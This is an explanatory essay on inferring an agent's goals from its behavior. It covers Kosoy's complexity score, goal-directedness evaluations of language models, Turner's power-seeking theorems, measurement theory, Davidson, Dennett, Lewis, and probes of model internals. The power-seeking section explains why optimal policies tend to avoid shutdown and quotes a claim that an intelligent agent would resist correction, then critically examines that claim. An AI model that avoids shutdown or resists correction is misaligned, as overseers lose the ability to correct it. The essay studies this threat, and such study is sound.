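Kosoy's proposal in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* compares the complexity of a goal with the complexity of the behavior needed to achieve it. If the agent's prior ζ is known, the score is

g₀(π) = sup over U of [min K(π′) − K(U)],

where K is Kolmogorov complexity and the minimum is over all policies π′ that get at least as much expected utility as π under ζ. (The supremum, or sup, is the maximum, or the limit if no utility reaches it.) In the full version, the observer also searches over priors and subtracts their complexity.

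For example, suppose a chess policy takes 10,000 bits to describe and the goal of winning takes 500. If every policy that plays at least as well takes 8,000 bits or more, the score is at least 7,500. A utility that rewards following the policy takes about 10,000 bits, so its score is about zero. The goal of losing also gets a low score, because a very short program can lose at least as often as the policy does. Unlike MEG, this score can therefore distinguish a utility from its negative.

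Kosoy presents the score as a reason to reject Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that behavior can't reveal preferences. But the score doesn't contradict their theorem, because it assumes the agent is trying to maximize expected utility under a simplicity prior. This assumption about the planner excludes the negated explanation.

Changing the programming language changes the full score by at most a constant. A computable policy can't score much higher than its own complexity, while AIXI, which is uncomputable, has an infinite score.

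A serious problem with the score, raised by a commenter on Kosoy's post, is that a program that searches for the best action can be very short, because it needs only the goal and a search procedure. If the chess policy consisted of the 500-bit goal and a 1,000-bit search, its score for that goal would be at most about 1,000, even if it played perfectly. Kosoy agreed and regards the score as a toy model. A realistic version would also count computing time, so a short program that needs an enormous search would no longer count as simple.

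Kosoy also conjectured that if AIXI's policy is optimal for two utilities, those utilities are the same up to scale and an added constant in the neighborhood of each possible history. Another commenter's question led Kosoy to a counterexample. We can change the utility to zero, its lowest value, for every history that follows some action the agent never takes. The policy is still optimal, so even an infinite score doesn't determine the utility.

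*PreDCA*, a summary of an alignment proposal by Kosoy, describes a variant that weights each utility U by 2^(−K(U)) divided by the chance that a random policy does at least as well as the agent. Suppose one utility has K(U) = 10 and a chance of 2^(−20), and another has K(U) = 40 and a chance of 2^(−45). Their weights are 2^10 and 2^5, so the simpler utility is 32 times as likely, even though a random policy is less likely to do as well as the agent on the other one.

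### Scores for language models

It would be hard to compute Kosoy's score for a modern language model, or to search a large class of utilities. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) instead measures how fully a model uses its abilities on a given task. A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it does no better than random. Suppose a model builds towers from blocks. If random choices produce an average height of 10, the model's abilities allow 30, and it reaches 25, its score is 0.75. A model that is bad at measuring blocks can still score 1 if it does its best.

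This score is an invariant only once the observer has fixed the level of ability. If the tests underestimate the model's ability, the score will be too high and may exceed 1. The score also concerns only the assigned goal, so a low score could mean that the model has a different goal or none.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of behavior with probes of the model's internal representations. The behavioral tests change the environment in controlled ways and include tasks with several goals. Changing the environment addresses a weakness of MEG, which measures only how well a goal predicts behavior in the situations the agent usually encounters.

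### Counting utilities

An alternative to computing a score is to ask whether most utilities would lead an agent to behave in a certain way. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves results of this kind for optimal policies in MDPs where the reward depends only on the state.

A simplified version of the video game Pac-Man shows the main idea. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can reach either a cherry or an apple. Take any three different values, such as 10, 5 and 0. There are six ways to assign them to the three outcomes:

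| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple |

Survival is optimal for four of the six utilities. The set of all utilities that result from rearranging the same values is called an orbit. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, say that an agent chooses B over A for most utilities, by a factor of n, if this holds in every orbit:

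(number of utilities that favor B) ≥ n × (number that favor A).

Ties count for neither side. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2. Since each orbit is finite, this definition of "most" doesn't require a probability distribution over utilities.

The argument for MDPs is similar. Suppose the options after going right include a copy of all the options after going left, with different states in the same arrangement. If a reward function makes going left better, swapping the rewards of the matching states gives a reward function that makes going right better. Going right is therefore optimal for at least as many reward functions in each orbit as going left is.

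Turner and colleagues define a state's power as the average, over some distribution of rewards, of how well an optimal agent can do from there:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s) − R(s)].

Here V\*(s) is the optimal value of the state. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent doesn't control which state it starts in. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of ½. If the agent can stay in its current state or move to one other and stay there, its power is ⅔, the average of the larger of two such numbers. Being shut down or destroyed usually leaves an agent with fewer options, so for most rewards the optimal policy avoids it.

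The result depends on how we divide up the outcomes. If the game had three ways to die and we counted each as a separate outcome, death would be optimal for three fifths of the utilities in an orbit of five different values.

### From most utilities to one system

A property that holds for most utilities is not an invariant. Pac-Man's survival is optimal for two thirds of the utilities in the table, but a particular agent may have one of the others.

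In an example from Turner and Tadepalli, an agent playing the video game Montezuma's Revenge chooses one of five first moves and takes the one with the highest immediate reward. The rewards for which it doesn't go down outnumber those for which it does by four to one. The same argument applies to each of the other four moves, so for each move we would predict that the agent doesn't make it. But the agent has to make one of the moves, so one of the five predictions will be wrong.

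As in the example with four options, turning a count into a probability requires an assumption about how likely each utility is. If every utility in an orbit is equally likely, Pac-Man survives with probability at least two thirds. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that because most goals conflict with ours, an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". The theorems don't establish this without such an assumption.

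The count also changes once we have observed the agent. Suppose we first watch Pac-Man choose between two of the outcomes in a smaller maze, then predict whether he will survive in the original maze.

| Observed choice | Utilities that fit | Utilities for which he survives |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | 4 |
| cherry over apple | 3 | 2 |
| cherry over ghost | 3 | 3 |
| ghost over cherry | 3 | 1 |

If he chooses the cherry over the apple, two thirds of the remaining utilities still lead to survival. If he chooses the cherry over the ghost, survival becomes an invariant, because the ghost can't be his favorite outcome. If he chooses the ghost over the cherry, only a minority do.

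Turner and Tadepalli's theorem applies to a restricted set of utilities only if the set still contains the rearranged utilities that the proof needs. Once we see Pac-Man choose the ghost over the cherry, swapping their values in a utility that fits this choice gives one that doesn't. For a trained system, we therefore have to count only the utilities that fit its known behavior. If we can't infer anything from that behavior about how the system ranks shutdown against the alternatives, the original majority may still hold, as in the second row.

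### Does training pick utilities at random?

A natural objection is that developers choose a reward and a training method and keep the systems that behave well, rather than drawing a utility at random. A trained system also may not maximize its training reward, or any other simple utility, as Turner himself has argued.

Turner and Tadepalli reply by counting inputs to the training process instead of the resulting agent's utilities. Let θ be an input, such as the developers' reward function, and let P(A | θ) be the probability that training produces a system that brings about A. An input favors A over B if P(A | θ) > P(B | θ). The process is retargetable from A to B if some rearrangement turns every input that favors A into one that favors B. If n different rearrangements do this and never produce the same input twice, then in every orbit (the set of all rearrangements of a given input), at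 least n times as many inputs favor B as favor A.

The proof doesn't require the trained system to be optimal, or even to have a utility. In one example, the input is a number from 1 to 6, and Pac-Man dies only if it is 1. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers saves him, so n is 5. But if Pac-Man always goes left, no swap helps and the theorem doesn't apply. Turner and Tadepalli argue that useful training methods have to be retargetable, because developers want to use them for many tasks. They speculate that more powerful methods will be more retargetable.

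This is a good answer to the complaint that trained systems aren't optimal, but only a partial answer to the one about randomness. Developers don't choose training rewards at random either, and a retargetable process gives them more control over the result. The theorem implies that most rewards would be bad choices if B is dangerous, such as avoiding shutdown. Whether developers can find an exception depends on how well they can predict or test what a reward will produce.

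## Whether the shared properties are all there is to an agent's beliefs and goals

Invariants are what an observer can learn about an agent from its policy. Philosophers disagree about whether there is always more to learn. For the noisy version of the robot that charges a low battery and works on a full one, some of the rewards that fit its behavior make it better to start with a full battery than a low one, and others make it worse. The robot may really have one of these rewards, even though its behavior doesn't show which, or its goal may be nothing more than what all these rewards have in common.

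Realists about beliefs and goals think one explanation is true because of how the agent works inside. Interpretationists think that how others can correctly interpret an agent determines what it believes. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes two versions of this view. Pure interpretationism holds that if we can interpret a system as having certain beliefs, it has them. Supplemented interpretationism adds background conditions, partly because some pure versions imply that thermometers have beliefs. Both versions need an account of what happens when several interpretations fit equally well.

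### Statements that survive a change of scale

The idea that only shared properties are real has a precise counterpart in the theory of measurement. In *Basic Measurement Theory*, Suppes and Zinnes (1963) ask when a statement about measured quantities is meaningful. Suppose yesterday's high was 100 degrees Fahrenheit and today's was 110, a ratio of 1.10. In Celsius, the highs are 37.8 and 43.3, a ratio of 1.15. The statement "today was 1.10 times as hot" therefore has no clear meaning unless we name a scale. But if the highs on three days are 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit, the first rise is 0.95 times the second in both Fahrenheit and Celsius, so we can compare the rises this way without naming either scale.

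By their definition, a numerical statement is meaningful if and only if no admissible change of scale alters whether it is true. An admissible change turns one correct assignment of numbers into another that uses the same numerical relations. We can multiply weights by any positive number, and for ordinary temperature and utility we can also add a constant.

If we replace changes of scale with changes of explanation, the meaningful statements are the invariants. For the noisy robot, we can meaningfully say that charging a full battery loses about 1.9 times as much value as working on a low one, but not that the robot is better off starting with a full battery.

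This verdict depends on what counts as evidence. Suppes and Zinnes point out that if the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius were not arbitrary, some meteorological experiment would distinguish them. Observing the robot at a second discount rate is such an experiment, since it shows which battery state is better. Someone who thinks invariants are all there is should therefore count as evidence everything the agent would do in any circumstances, not only what an observer has seen.

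The history of temperature gives a further reason for caution. Suppes and Zinnes set aside absolute temperature, which has a zero point that isn't arbitrary. In kelvins, the temperatures of the two days are 310.9 and 316.5, and their ratio is 1.02. The ordinary scales couldn't give a meaningful ratio, but physicists found one when they learned more about heat. Learning more about an agent's internal workings might similarly answer questions about its goals that now have no answer.

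### Davidson and the two thermometers

The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that rival interpretations of a person were usually as harmless as rival temperature scales. *A Defense of Derangement* (Pietroski 1994) quotes him as writing that indeterminacy shows that "certain apparent distinctions are not significant". If the utilities 1, 2 and 3 describe someone's preferences among three options, then so do −17, −2 and 13, which are the original numbers multiplied by 15, minus 32. As Pietroski explains, water doesn't have an indeterminate freezing point just because we can call it 32°F or 0°C. In the same way, two correct descriptions of a person's thoughts don't make the thoughts vague or unreal.

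The comparison works well for these utilities but is harder to accept for Bolker's theorem, even though a known formula also connects the explanations there. In the example of the agent that cares only about tomorrow's weather, one explanation makes sun twice as likely as rain and another makes it half as likely. By the standard of Suppes and Zinnes, it would then be meaningless to say that the agent considers sun more likely than rain. Davidson had more evidence, because he also used what people say. But an observer who had only the preferences would have to deny that there is any fact about such an ordinary belief.

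The negated pair (−p, −R) is the hardest case, but it too has a simple formula, which is to change the sign of every reward and reverse the planner. Its closest counterpart is a thermometer that gives lower numbers to hotter things. Suppes and Zinnes wouldn't count this as an admissible change of scale, because it also changes which numerical relation stands for "hotter". Still, anyone who knows the thermometer is reversed can read it correctly. Similarly, "it makes R as high as possible" and "it makes −R as low as possible" describe the same behavior.

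Problems arise when someone keeps the reward and discards the planner. For example, the helper that believed the reward was −R would make the robot charge forever. This is like reading the reversed thermometer in the usual way and turning up the heating in a heat wave. We can find out which way a thermometer runs by putting it in hot water. If a similar test is possible for goals, then there is more to an agent's goals than the invariants of its behavior. Otherwise, there is no fact about which reward the helper should use.

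Davidson would have rejected the negated pair, because he thought that an interpreter should try to find a person "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". But then this principle excludes the pair, and the comparison with temperature scales does not explain why we should accept the principle.

### Dennett and the two patterns

Dennett also thinks beliefs are real, but he finds Davidson's comparison flawed. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) begins with pictures made of 900 black and white dots. A computer printed alternating groups of ten black and ten white dots, which form vertical bars, and added random errors. We can describe such a picture by listing all 900 dots, or by describing the bars and listing the exceptions. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the complete list. Beliefs and desires meet this standard because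 they let us predict behavior without tracing every event in the brain.

Two people may find different patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines Brown and Jones, who attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to a woman named Ella. Each expects to be wrong some of the time and treats the errors as noise. Suppose that out of 1,000 predictions, both are right 850 times, only Brown is right 50 times, and only Jones is right 50 times, so each is right 90 percent of the time. Dennett thinks that if there is no pattern in their successes that either could use to improve, no deeper fact makes one of them right about Ella's real beliefs. This could be true even if they disagree about something as serious as whether she will kill herself.

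This disagreement is different from the one between two rationalizations of a policy, because those never make different predictions about it. Dennett allows explanations that fit only approximately, so his class of acceptable explanations is larger, and an observer who adopts it can expect fewer invariants.

A defender of Davidson could reply that Brown and Jones can't predict Ella's actions from her beliefs and desires alone. They also need a theory of how she turns those into actions, and they might disagree only about that theory. This is a fair point, but that theory is the planner, so the original problem returns.

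Dennett's standard for real patterns doesn't exclude the negated pair either. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a pair and its negation are almost equally complex, so if one gives a short description of the behavior, the other usually does too. Dennett also requires an interpretation to make the person's beliefs, desires and intentions fit together rationally. He thinks we can reject an interpretation when its defenders have to invent ever stranger beliefs to save it, such as Ella's belief that the bullets were chocolates wrapped in foil.

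### Lewis and the missing constraints

The philosopher David Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines that we know every physical fact about a man named Karl and want to work out what he believes, desires and means. He proposes six constraints on the answer. Four of them concern language. For example, Karl's beliefs should be the same whether we express them in his language or in ours. The other two apply to agents that don't speak:

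- The Rationalization Principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give good reasons for what he does. Lewis hopes to make this precise by requiring each action to have the highest expected utility of those available, or to tie for it.
- The Principle of Charity requires Karl to believe and desire roughly what we would if we had had his life. More exactly, there should be one way of learning from evidence, and one set of basic values, that approximately explain both his attitudes and ours.

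Of the five explanations of the robot, rationalization excludes the two in which the planner makes the reward as low as possible. In its decision-theoretic form, it allows the reward of zero, because every action is then tied for best, and it also allows the reward for following the policy. Charity has to exclude those two, on the grounds that people usually want something, and want more than to do whatever they are already doing.

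Charity is harder to apply to a machine than to a person. Lewis accepts that training may change a person's basic values, so that someone learns to like raw eel. Training might give an AI system goals that no human has, and an observer who assumed its values were like ours would then misread it. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, raise a related problem for human interpreters, which is that three people with different beliefs and desires would charitably interpret the same woman in three different ways.

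Hattiangadi and Stefánsson assume that there is a fact about what the woman believes. They argue that existing decision theories can't help an interpreter find it, because each leaves several interpretations open, doesn't apply to ordinary people, or requires information the interpreter can't have. For example, the theorems start from preferences, but a preference for tea over coffee is already a psychological state with content. A man who reaches for a cup of tea may prefer tea, or he may prefer coffee and think the cup contains it.

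Lewis accepts that some questions about Karl have no definite answer. There may be no interpretation that satisfies all the constraints perfectly, and different compromises may be equally good, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he refuses to accept that two different interpretations could both be perfect. If someone proved that the known constraints allow this, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints.

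Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is a proof of this kind for a single constraint, that the planner and the reward must yield the policy. They also conclude that something is missing, which they call a normative assumption. Lewis would say that the missing constraints belong to the common-sense theory that defines the words "belief" and "desire". Someone who said that the robot wanted to charge forever but always did the opposite of what it wanted would then be misusing the word "want". This explains why people find the negated pair absurd, but it doesn't help much with unfamiliar systems, for which common sense provides few constraints.

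Lewis's starting point also differs from Davidson's. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that Davidson starts from facts about behavior and Lewis from all the physical facts, while researchers who study AI systems can start from facts about computation. So for Lewis, two agents with the same policy could have different beliefs. He later decided that even the physical facts about Karl were too narrow a basis. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis writes that he had stated the problem "in an unduly individualistic way", which would have been right only if Karl were a unique being. For a trained network, it isn't clear which other systems are of the same kind. They might be exact copies, networks from other training runs, or all networks with the same architecture.

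### Four programs with one policy

The realist's main argument is that different mechanisms can produce the same behavior. Any of these four programs could control the robot:

- Maximizer stores the original reward, which is 0.2 for working on a low battery, 1 for working on a full one and 0 for charging. It calculates the long-run value of each action with γ = 0.9 and takes the action with the highest value.
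- Minimizer stores the same numbers with their signs reversed and takes the action with the lowest long-run value.
- Greedy stores 1 for charging a low battery, 1 for working on a full one and 0 for the other two actions. It takes the action with the highest number and never looks ahead.
- Lookup stores only two instructions, "if low, charge" and "if full, work".

The programs have the same policy, so no one can tell them apart by observing the unmodified robot. But an engineer who can edit the stored numbers will see differences.

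| Program | Add 0.3 to the number for working on a low battery | Set the number for working on a full battery to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | works when low | works when low |
| Minimizer | no change | works when low |
| Greedy | no change | still charges when low, no preference when full |
| Lookup | no such number | no such number |

The second edit concerns a full battery, but it changes what Maximizer and Minimizer do with a low one, because charging to full is no longer worthwhile. This is good evidence that they plan ahead. Greedy and Lookup don't plan ahead, even though both behave as if they did. A realist can reasonably say that the explanation that cites long-run planning is true of Maximizer and Minimizer but false of Greedy and Lookup.

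Dennett would accept that such differences exist but doubt that they always matter. He describes a second way to print the bars, which starts with blurred clusters of dots and repeatedly sharpens their edges. A careful observer could distinguish the two methods, because the second more often puts an edge slightly out of place. But Dennett thinks it can be rational to ignore this and describe both pictures as bars. Ignoring such differences is sensible for someone who only wants to predict the robot, but someone who plans to retrain or modify it needs to know which program it has.

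Dennett also denies that a device always has one true program. Two people might agree about everything a machine will do but interpret it as two different Turing machines, and so disagree about which of its outputs are errors. He thinks the question of which machine it really is has no answer. Experiments like those in the table narrow the choice of interpretations, because an interpretation must also predict what happens after each edit, but several may still fit.

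The difference between Maximizer and Minimizer is much less informative. The first edit changes what Maximizer does but not what Minimizer does, because Maximizer favors higher numbers and Minimizer favors lower ones. Subtracting 0.3 would do the reverse. But an engineer would probably call Minimizer's numbers costs, and a program that minimizes costs pursues its goal well. Nothing in the code shows that Minimizer has the goal of charging forever and is terrible at achieving it. Even complete knowledge of these two programs doesn't determine whether to attribute a reward or its negation to either of them.

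More complicated systems might provide better evidence. Suppose that the same stored numbers also control which repairs the robot orders and which habits it strengthens, and that every other part of the system acts to raise them. We might then conclude that high numbers are the goal and that the part that chooses actions has a reversed sign. This seems reasonable, but it assumes that most of the system works correctly. Other philosophers would look for pleasure or suffering. *AI Wellbeing* notes that if desires depend on such feelings, and artificial systems can't be conscious, then these systems have no desires.

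### Looking for a goal inside a language model

Because researchers can't read a trained network's goal from a labeled list of rewards, they train small models, called probes, to predict some fact about the agent's situation from the network's internal activations. If a probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that fact.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* applies this method to a language model that has to reach a goal square in a two-dimensional grid. The researchers compared the model's moves with optimal ones, varying the grid's size and the number of obstacles, then used probes to look for a map of the grid and for plans several moves ahead. They found that the model non-linearly encodes a coarse map that preserves the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent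 with what the probes found. When the model reasoned before acting, its activations contained less about the layout of the grid and more about the next move.

The policy alone doesn't show any of this. An enormous lookup table could make the same moves without representing the grid as a map, so the experiment is evidence against lookup-table explanations. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a network may contain information it never uses, and a non-linear probe may do some of the calculation itself. Editing the activations would be a better test. If researchers moved the goal's position in the model's internal map and the agent then walked to the new position, that would show the agent uses the map.

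The results could also help explain the agent's mistakes. Suppose the agent stops one square to the left of the goal. From its behavior alone, we can't tell whether it had a false belief about where the goal was and planned well, or knew where the goal was and planned badly. If a probe shows that its internal map puts the goal where it stopped, that supports the first explanation, provided we assume that the agent tries to reach the square its map marks as the goal.

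Calling the square a goal requires the same assumption about the planner. An agent that wanted to avoid the square would also need to know where it was. If such an agent had a reversed planner, it would walk to the square, and to the new position after an edit. The probe therefore finds a location, and researchers interpret it as a goal because they gave the model the task and saw it move in that direction. This interpretation is sensible, but it doesn't exclude the negated pair. The method would also be harder to use on a system with an unknown goal, because researchers wouldn't know what to train the probe to find.

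### When there are no separate parts

Both sides of this dispute tend to assume that a system has a planner, beliefs and a utility function. They disagree about whether there is a fact about which ones it has. A learned system may not have separate parts that correspond to any of them.

Lewis took this possibility seriously even for people. Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* quotes him as writing that "the contentful unit is the entire system of beliefs and desires", which may or may not divide into smaller pieces. He also thought that belief states are probably patterns of neural connections, and that we label them with contents, much as we label temperatures with numbers, to keep track of their causes and effects. On this view, the state is real and has a definite causal role, but it needn't contain a separate part for each belief we attribute.

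In the umbrella example, the person's decision depends only on the chance of rain multiplied by the loss from getting wet. Suppose training produces a network that stores this product as a single number, 2. The invariants are then all there is to the network's beliefs and goals. Even someone who understood every connection in it couldn't tell whether it assigns rain a probability of 0.2 or 0.8, because it contains neither a probability nor a loss.

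Another network might store 0.2 as the chance of rain and use it to decide whether to carry an umbrella, water the garden or cancel a picnic. If an engineer changed this number to 0.8, all three decisions would shift as a greater chance of rain would justify. That would be a good reason to call the number a belief, and a realist would be right that the belief was there all along. In the first network, the engineer would have to change each decision separately.

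The two networks could still make exactly the same choices before anyone edits them. So one system may have a definite belief about rain, beyond what its choices determine, while another does not, and a single system may have such definite beliefs about some things but not others.
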